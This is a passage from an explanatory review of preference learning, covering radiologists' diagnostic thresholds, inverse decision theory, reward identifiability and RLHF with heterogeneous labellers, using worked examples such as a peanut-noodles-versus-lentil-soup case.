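where Φ⁻¹ of a share is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. The researchers estimate ν̄ at 1.635 and the average β at 6.71. With these values, a radiologist whose skill is 0.76 (the 10th percentile) diagnoses 11.8 per cent of the patients at risk, while one whose skill is 0.93 (the 90th) diagnoses 9.5 per cent. They weigh the two errors identically, but the less skilled radiologist has to be more cautious.

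In the model, giving every radiologist average skill would remove 39 per cent of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78 per cent in miss rates. Giving them all the same preferences would remove 29 per cent of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on miss rates. These shares depend on the bell curves, which let the researchers infer each radiologist's skill and preference from the two observed rates.

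The more skilled radiologists were older and more experienced, but they also spent longer on their reports. Part of their skill may therefore come from effort, which depends partly on what they want.

Ignoring skill can also reverse conclusions about treatment. Economists often measure the effect of a decision by comparing people who happened to get a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. This method assumes that all the judges rank cases in the same order. Applied to these radiologists, it would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it. In a simulation where each diagnosis lowered the chance of a miss by 15 percentage points on average, the method estimated a 10-point increase. Allowing for each radiologist's true skill gave the right answer, but allowing for estimated skill overstated the benefit.

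In simulations by Chan and colleagues, imposing one threshold on everyone slightly reduced welfare, as it did with Boyd. Combining the impressions of two radiologists closed 35 per cent of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the two radiologists never make the same mistake for the same reason.

### Bounds that hold whatever the doctor saw

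Without assuming bell curves, a learner can look for a range of preferences instead of a single value. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed the general approach for games in which the analyst doesn't know what each player knows. With a single decision-maker, the learner only has to check whether that person could have done better by always replacing one of her choices with another.

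If Boyd had cleared everyone she diagnosed, she would have had 22.5 fewer false alarms and 7.5 more misses per hundred patients. So if she chose well, she must think a miss is at least 22.5/7.5 = 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If she had instead diagnosed everyone she cleared, she would have had 2.5 fewer misses and 67.5 more false alarms, so she must think a miss is at most 67.5/2.5 = 27 times as bad. This range includes her true ratio of 5 but excludes the 171 that the learner inferred by assuming equal skill.

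The range holds whether Boyd relied on the X-ray, the patient's cough or a remark from a nurse. If diagnosing was the better choice each time she did it, given what she knew, it must also have been better on average across all those times. Even without a record of misses, the learner can infer that her ratio must be at least 2, because she diagnoses 30 patients in a hundred and only 10 are ill, so she raises at least two false alarms for each case she catches.

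A range is enough for some decisions. If a second scan would catch one more case for every two false alarms it added, Boyd would want it, because her ratio is at least 3. But the same calculation for Ames gives a range of 0.47 to 171, which is too wide to be of much use.

The bounds assume that the doctor understands how reliable her own information is. Suppose Boyd thought misses and false alarms equally bad but wrongly believed that she read 95 per cent of scans correctly. She would think that a patient with a bad-looking scan had a 68 per cent chance of being ill, and would make the same diagnoses. The learner would still calculate a range of 3 to 27, which excludes her true ratio of 1.

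### Why hard cases are more informative

Boyd's range is much narrower than Ames's even though she is worse at reading scans. Ames's patients are either probably ill or almost certainly healthy, and doctors with very different attitudes to risk would treat them the same way. Boyd's decisions are closer calls, so fewer attitudes are consistent with them.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They study inverse decision theory, which uses someone's yes-or-no decisions to infer how they weigh false alarms against misses. They assign a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss, so Boyd's ratio of 5 corresponds to c = 1/6. The best rule is to say yes whenever the probability that yes is correct is at least c. The learner calculates this probability for each case from what the decision-maker saw, orders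 the cases from least to most probable, and finds the point where the decisions change from no to yes.

If every case is certain, all the probabilities are 0 or 1 and the change could come anywhere in between. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then find c, however many decisions it sees. Otherwise, to estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

log(2/δ) / (p × ε) decisions

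where p measures how densely the cases are packed around c. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p would be 1, and 185 decisions would give c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. For someone like Boyd, this would place the ratio between about 4.4 and 5.8. If cases near the threshold were ten times rarer, the learner would need 1,845 decisions. No method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

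Uncertainty helps only when it puts cases near the threshold. A thousand patients who each had a 50 per cent chance of being ill would show only that Boyd's c was at most 0.5.

The key assumption is that the learner sees what the decision-maker saw and knows what probability it implied. Laidlaw and Russell relax this in one direction by allowing the decision-maker to ignore some of the data. In their example, a busy emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for heart attacks might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which data she uses, it can recalculate the probabilities from those data alone and doesn't need to observe any more decisions than before.

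If the learner doesn't know what information a doctor used, the same decision can imply different limits on c. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack given his full record, but a 30 per cent chance given only his blood pressure and heart rate. If a doctor treats him after reading the full record, her c is at most 0.1, but if she didn't look at his electrocardiogram, it could be as high as 0.3. The learner can test whether she used it by comparing her decisions for patients who differ only in their electrocardiograms. But at high precision, halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions, compared with twice as many if the learner knew what she used.

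The proof also needs a smoothness condition. For example, this rules out a case where someone using different data could have made the same decisions as the doctor, but could no longer match her if her c changed. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which the condition fails and the learner can't find c at all.

All of this concerns a doctor who uses less information than the learner has, but a doctor may also notice something nobody has recorded, such as that a patient looks grey. She may treat him and send home someone whose recorded data look worse, so her decisions no longer change from no to yes at a single point. This matters for one use Laidlaw and Russell propose, estimating c separately for insured and uninsured patients to check whether a doctor treats the groups alike. If she knows her insured patients better and the learner lacks that knowledge, a difference in information could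 look like discrimination.

### The same person in different surroundings

Because the disease is rare, Boyd clears patients whose scans look clear to her. In an epidemic, a clear-looking scan would be less reassuring. If 37.5 per cent of her patients had the disease, one whose scan looked clear to her would have a one-in-six chance of being ill. At any higher prevalence, she would diagnose everyone. A learner that knew she read 75 per cent of scans correctly could work out her ratio of 5 from the prevalence at which she switched.

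Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much a learner can gain by choosing the environments in which it watches a demonstrator. Some ambiguity remains whatever the learner chooses. No experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in units and lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Nor can any experiment rule out a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour. But when two rewards lead to the same behaviour only in some environments, the learner can distinguish them by watching the demonstrator in a different one. If the learner can set the transition probabilities however it likes, a small number of experiments removes all of this second kind of ambiguity. If it has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative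 one each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan. Both results assume that the demonstrator has the same reward in every environment and behaves optimally in each.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider demonstrators who use softmax choice. Suppose the learner knows the probability of every action in one environment. The reward then satisfies

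reward(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × the expected value of V(next state)

but the learner can put any numbers it likes in for V and obtain a reward that fits, so there is one free number for each state. Watching a second expert with the same reward in a different environment gives another equation of this form, with its own V. Since both must produce the same reward, the learner gets a set of linear equations with two unknowns for every state. The solution is unique, up to adding a constant to the reward, exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2 × (number of states) − 1. An earlier section mentioned a proof that two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward. This condition gives the learner a way to check whether two particular environments are different enough, and it needs only their transition probabilities and discount factors.

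Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the demonstrator's actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully. For example, if two people differ only in that one likes sunshine and the other doesn't care about it, they will act alike in every environment where neither can do anything about the weather. Not knowing which of them likes sunshine does no harm until a machine has to make a choice that affects how much of it they get, such as whether to book one of them a holiday in Spain.

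These results assume that the learner still knows what the demonstrator can see when the environment changes. In practice, what the demonstrator can see often changes too. Suppose the hospital buys a better scanner before the epidemic, and Boyd now reads 85 per cent of scans correctly. She will start diagnosing everyone only when 53 per cent of her patients are ill. A learner that still assumes she reads 75 per cent correctly will infer that she considers a miss only 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Observing more environments helps separate information from preference only if the learner knows how the demonstrator's information differs between them.

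### If the demonstrator may be irrational

Every method so far assumes that the demonstrator makes good use of at least some of her information, apart from a limited amount of randomness. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that without some assumption of this kind, behaviour cannot reveal a reward, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Their argument treats behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. Boyd's diagnoses fit at least four combinations:

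| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | A miss is five times as bad as a false alarm |
| Chooses the worst action | A miss is five times as good as a false alarm |
| Chooses the best action | 1 for doing exactly what Boyd does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards | Zero for everything |

All four explanations predict the same actions in every hospital and every epidemic, so observing more of Boyd's behaviour can't distinguish them. But a machine that tries to give Boyd what she wants would act very differently depending on which one it accepted. If it accepted the second, it would try to miss as many cases as possible.

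The strange explanations are about as complicated as the sensible one, if we use a standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. To state the fourth, take the shortest program that produces Boyd's behaviour and add that her reward is zero. The third also needs only a short addition to that program, and the second is the first with two minus signs. The sensible explanation has to produce her behaviour too, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

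One reply is that a small difference in length may be enough. The shortest program for Boyd's behaviour is probably the sensible explanation, which calculates a probability and compares two costs, and the strange explanations only add to it. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a strange explanation three bits longer would be one-eighth as likely as the sensible one. But another programming language could reverse a difference this small. The reply is also weaker for real people, because they make mistakes. A full account of someone's values and biases has to specify which of her actions were mistakes, while a program that only reproduces her behaviour can leave this out.

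A better reply is to assume a particular kind of irrationality, as Laidlaw and Russell do with the doctor who ignores some data but makes the best use of the rest. Under that assumption, and the conditions described above, they can recover her exact trade-off even though her decisions are not the best possible. They also show that it isn't enough to assume that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, even with unlimited data, because a threshold that is slightly wrong for one trade-off is exactly right for another. Replying this way means accepting Armstrong and Mindermann's main conclusion that the learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing their behaviour.

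Boyd's misses show how well she reads scans, which her behaviour alone doesn't, but not how well she thinks she reads them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in their own results, too, a radiologist's threshold may reflect either her preferences or a mistaken belief about her skill. As an exercise, they assumed that all the radiologists had the average preference, and calculated how skilled each would have to think she was to choose the threshold she did. For a minority, no belief about their skill could explain a threshold as low as theirs. Most of the rest would have judged their own skill fairly accurately, though the less skilled ones would have tended to overrate themselves. The researchers could test this by asking radiologists how likely they think pneumonia is in each patient, the kind of question Manski recommends, and comparing the answers with how many of the patients they send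 home come back ill.

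## Preference labels from people in different situations

Chan and colleagues could check radiologists' diagnoses against which patients later came back ill. Companies that train chatbots on people's judgements usually have no such check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company first trains a language model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good answers. Next, it shows people a prompt with two of the model's answers, and they pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that explain these picks. Finally, the company uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

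The people who pick, known as labellers, are the demonstrators here. The reward model assumes softmax choice between two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(labeller picks A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

The reward model's scores depend only on the prompt and the answers, but a labeller's picks also depend on what she knows, what she needs and what the company told her to value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the picks but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which is slightly better for most users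 and much worse for those who need the money.

### Peanut noodles or lentil soup

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot what to cook, and labellers compare two answers, peanut noodles (A) and lentil soup (B). For 60 per cent of labellers, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5. The other 40 per cent know of a peanut allergy, which makes A worth 0 and B worth 1. If all labellers pick the answer worth more to them, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and the chatbot learns to suggest the noodles. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while that of B is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

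The picks show which answer each labeller prefers but not by how much. They would carry some of that information if labellers chose less consistently when they saw little difference between the answers. Suppose labellers use softmax choice with a weight of 10 on value. The 60 per cent who see little difference then pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while the others almost never pick it. A wins 44 per cent of comparisons overall, so the reward model correctly ranks B first.

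Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell from comparisons with hidden context which answer has the higher average value. Their proof uses two populations. In the first, half of the labellers value B at 3 units more than A and the other half at 1 unit less, so B is better by 1 unit on average. In the second, half value B at 1 unit more and half at 3 units less, so A is better by 1 unit on average. If people always pick what they prefer, both populations split evenly, so their picks don't show which answer is better on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single chatbot serves a mixed population best by maximizing the average reward, but also states that nobody can learn this average from anonymous picks.

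### Why the scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, provided the model can give each answer any score and labellers compare every pair equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. For pairwise comparisons, an answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers.

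The proof starts from the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. Setting the slope of the fit with respect to A's score to zero gives

the sum over other answers c of σ(score of A − score of c) = the sum over c of A's recorded share of wins against c

This is feature matching, with each answer as its own feature. The wins the model predicts for an answer add up to that answer's wins in the record.

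Suppose A has more recorded wins than B. If A's score were no higher than B's, the model would predict that A does no better than B against any third answer and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total of wins would then be no higher than B's. But the predicted totals equal the recorded ones, and A's recorded total is higher, so A must have the higher score. A penalty on large scores doesn't affect the argument.

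The fit is convex, so a bad search isn't to blame for the noodles. The reward model just has no variable for the allergy.

With only two answers, Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. The results can differ when the company adds a third. Suppose answer C is cheese on toast, which the 60 per cent like least and the 40 per cent rank between the soup and the noodles.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
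|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, peanut noodles | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B, lentil soup | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C, cheese on toast | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The soup now comes first, although nobody's preference between soup and noodles has changed. The noodles still beat each of the other answers head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose an option that does so as a known defect of Borda count. The defect happens to help here, but it does harm in an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, where an option with an average value of 6 loses to one with an average of 2.8 even though 60 per cent of people prefer the first.

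Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer cheese on toast to soup, the soup's total would fall to 0.8 and the noodles would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers therefore have an incentive to misreport what they like.

Borda count uses each labeller's ranking of the answers and ignores how far apart they are. *The Sign Estimator* makes a similar criticism, that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that Borda count and average value rank answers the same way if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. An allergy doesn't do this, because it affects only some dishes.

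### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version the range is a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and

P(labeller picks A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The other version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced values. A single comparison can't reveal the spread, since A could win 60 per cent of the time with a small lead and a small spread or with a large lead and a large one. But an answer that wins about half the time against both terrible and excellent rivals must have a wide spread. The formula treats the values of A and B as independent, which is only approximately right, because the same allergy lowers one and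 raises the other.

The researchers tested DPL on a public dataset from Anthropic, an AI company. Labellers had compared half of the answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both halves doesn't include which standard applied. The original prompts often revealed the standard, however, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were requests for something harmful. The researchers therefore used another language model, GPT-3.5, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

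They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions of DPL judge an answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of possible scores instead of the mean.

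| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

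The best cautious version preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model, and agreed with people on helpfulness 2 points less often. The improvement came from caution, since DPL did worse than the standard model when it used the mean. Caution would also favor the soup in the dinner example, because the soup is worth 0.5 at worst and the noodles 0. The researchers tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

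DPL also estimates how much of the variation in value the visible text explains. With the bell curve, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With ten values, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two standards lowered the share in both versions, so DPL detected the hidden context. But the share means little on its own, because 0.53 was the result for the mixed data with the bell curve and for the harmlessness data alone with ten values.

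### Giving each labeller a type

DPL can show that people disagree about an answer, but not who would like it. To work that out, the learner needs to know which picks came from the same person. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume a fixed number of labeller types and find them with EM, which other researchers also used to find the intentions behind demonstrated paths. They combine EM with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the picks without a separate reward model, and train one copy of the chatbot for each type.

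One test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people, each answering 32 questions. Averaged across the four countries, the typed chatbots picked the preferred answer 73.5 per cent of the time, and a single chatbot did so 73.0 per cent of the time. With the typed chatbots, accuracy was 3 points higher for Britain and nearly 2 points lower for Indonesia. They favoured the preferred answers by margins 29 to 39 per cent larger, so they were more confident but barely more accurate. The researchers matched each country with whichever typed chatbot did best on that country's test data, which gives the typed method a small advantage.

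*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model can fail to capture a minority's preferences. GPT-4 played two groups of labellers with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of one group's picks and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 per cent of that group's picks but only 42 per cent of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

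Their remedy uses a simpler form of EM, which assigns each labeller entirely to one group, and fits one reward model per group. They then train one chatbot, improving it at each step for whichever group is worst off. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons when judging by the first group's tastes and 60 per cent when judging by the second's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model got 55 and 45 per cent with the ten-to-one split, and 56 and 52 per cent with equal groups. The second comparison is fairer, because the new method's reward models were also trained on equal groups. With only 50 test prompts, some of the remaining gap could be chance.

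The worst-off rule also depends on how one group's values compare with another's, which can't be inferred from the labellers' picks. For the dinner suggestion, the rule compares the worst value of the noodles, 0, with the worst value of the soup, 0.5, and chooses the soup. If we add 1 to both values for the labellers who know of the allergy, their picks stay the same, but the worst values become 0.6 for the noodles and 0.5 for the soup, so the rule chooses the noodles.

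Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimizing the largest regret, which is how much a type loses compared with its own best chatbot. The noodles give one type a regret of 1 and the soup gives the other a regret of 0.1, and adding a constant to a type's rewards changes neither number. In the poll experiment, the largest regret was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with an ordinary single chatbot. Regret still depends on the scale of each type's rewards, and a type that picks more consistently will seem to have more at stake.

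People may not fall into a few types. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each person by a vector, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. One neural network reads several of a person's picks and outputs a probability distribution over her vector. A second network scores answers given the vector. The researchers train the two together to maximize

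average log-probability of the person's picks, given the vector − distance of the vector's distribution from a standard one

This is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, like the one EM raises in each round. The first network takes the place of the E-step, and it can also handle a new user after seeing a few of her choices. Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models for language were 10 to 25 per cent better than existing ones. More recent methods, such as those in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), also infer a new person's reward from a few comparisons.

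### Are two options enough?

In the 2025 version of their paper, subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each labeller makes only one pick between two answers, even infinitely many labellers may not reveal the types. Suppose half of the labellers like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. The labellers then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

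Asking labellers to choose among three answers can distinguish these populations. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step up in length adds 2 units of reward for half of the labellers and subtracts 2 for the rest. The medium answer is nobody's favourite, so only 12 per cent pick it, while 44 per cent pick each of the others. If nobody cared about length, a third would pick each answer. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem by Fox, Kim and colleagues which shows that one choice among three options from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires softmax choice, a reward that is linear in known features, enough variety in those features, and preferences that are unrelated to which answers a person sees. The last condition may fail when people write their own prompts, since nurses and lawyers, for example, ask about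 different things.

The word "necessity" is too strong, however, because two choices from the same person also help to tell a divided population from an indifferent one. In the divided population, someone who compares two such pairs, each one step apart in length, chooses the longer option both times or the shorter option both times in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if nobody cares about length. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves prove that enough varied choices between two options identify a person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

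Even single two-way picks can be enough to tell whether people are divided over length or don't care about it, if the learner may assume that they agree about something else. In the problematic population, every labeller has an exact opposite, which would include people who prefer wrong answers. Suppose instead that everyone values correctness at 2 units. When a correct answer and a wrong one are equally long, 88 per cent pick the correct one, whether or not people care about length. When the lengths differ by one step, the figure stays at 88 per cent if nobody cares about length but falls to 74 per cent if people are divided over it.

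Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-way format on simulated people who each made one choice. The people had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose for the opposites, as the theory predicts, from 52 to 58 per cent for one and from 55 to 58 per cent for the other. It fell from 65 to 63 per cent for the third personality. Chatbots trained with the true types and much more data reached 71 to 77 per cent, so most of the gap remained even with three options.

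### Different wants or different knowledge

Suppose the labellers in the dinner example are judging dinners for themselves, and 40 per cent of them have the allergy. They want different dinners, so the company has to decide how to weigh their interests. The noodles would win a majority vote, but the soup has the higher average value. A chatbot that first asked each user about allergies would do better than either dish, with an average value of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

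Now suppose the labellers are all judging for the one person who asked, and 40 per cent have seen an earlier message in which she mentions her allergy. The soup is worth 1 to her and the noodles 0. The labellers all want her to have a good dinner but know different things, so the learner should pool their evidence rather than weigh conflicting interests. Suppose labellers pick the wrong answer by mistake 10 per cent of the time, given what they know, and that six out of ten pick the noodles and four pick the soup. Each labeller picks the soup with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 if she has an allergy, and 0.1 if she doesn't. The picks are therefore (0.42/0.1)⁴ × (0.58/0.9)⁶ ≈ 22 times as likely if she has an allergy, although most of them were for the noodles.

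The labels can be identical in the two cases, and most methods assume one case from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models in which labellers follow one shared reward more or less closely, and others in which each person or group has its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes the first approach. Its model multiplies the difference in true reward by a reliability that depends on the labeller's context, and the reliability can be negative for people who tend to pick the worse answer. From the dinner labels alone, this model could treat either group as the one picking the worse answer. Methods that sort labellers into types assume instead that each type has its own reward, so they would learn that one type wants this woman to have peanut noodles.

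Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a learner can find out by changing how it collects labels. An even split may mean that everyone is guessing, that people are firmly divided, or that everyone is indifferent but has to choose. Letting people abstain reveals the indifference. Asking the same person twice reveals the firm division, which they measure as

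2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with herself)

In the dinner example, if labellers never make mistakes, two people disagree 48 per cent of the time and each person always gives the same answer when asked again, so the measure is 0.96. If everyone instead picked the noodles at random with probability 0.6, the disagreement rates between people and within one person would both be 48 per cent, and the measure would be zero. Saravanan and colleagues have tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

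They suggest personalizing the chatbot when the lasting disagreement is large and few people abstain, though they don't claim that such disagreement always reflects different values. In the dinner example, a labeller who has read the message about the allergy will always pick the soup, and one who hasn't will always pick the noodles, so the company can't tell from repeated questions whether they know different things or want different things. It could find out by showing everyone the message. Labellers judging for the woman would then switch to soup, while those choosing their own dinner would have no reason to.

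Pooling labels works only if some labellers have the relevant information. In the reverse problem, the labellers see less than the chatbot does. If none of them can tell which of two computer programs works, they may pick the one that looks more convincing, and combining their picks differently won't reveal which one works.
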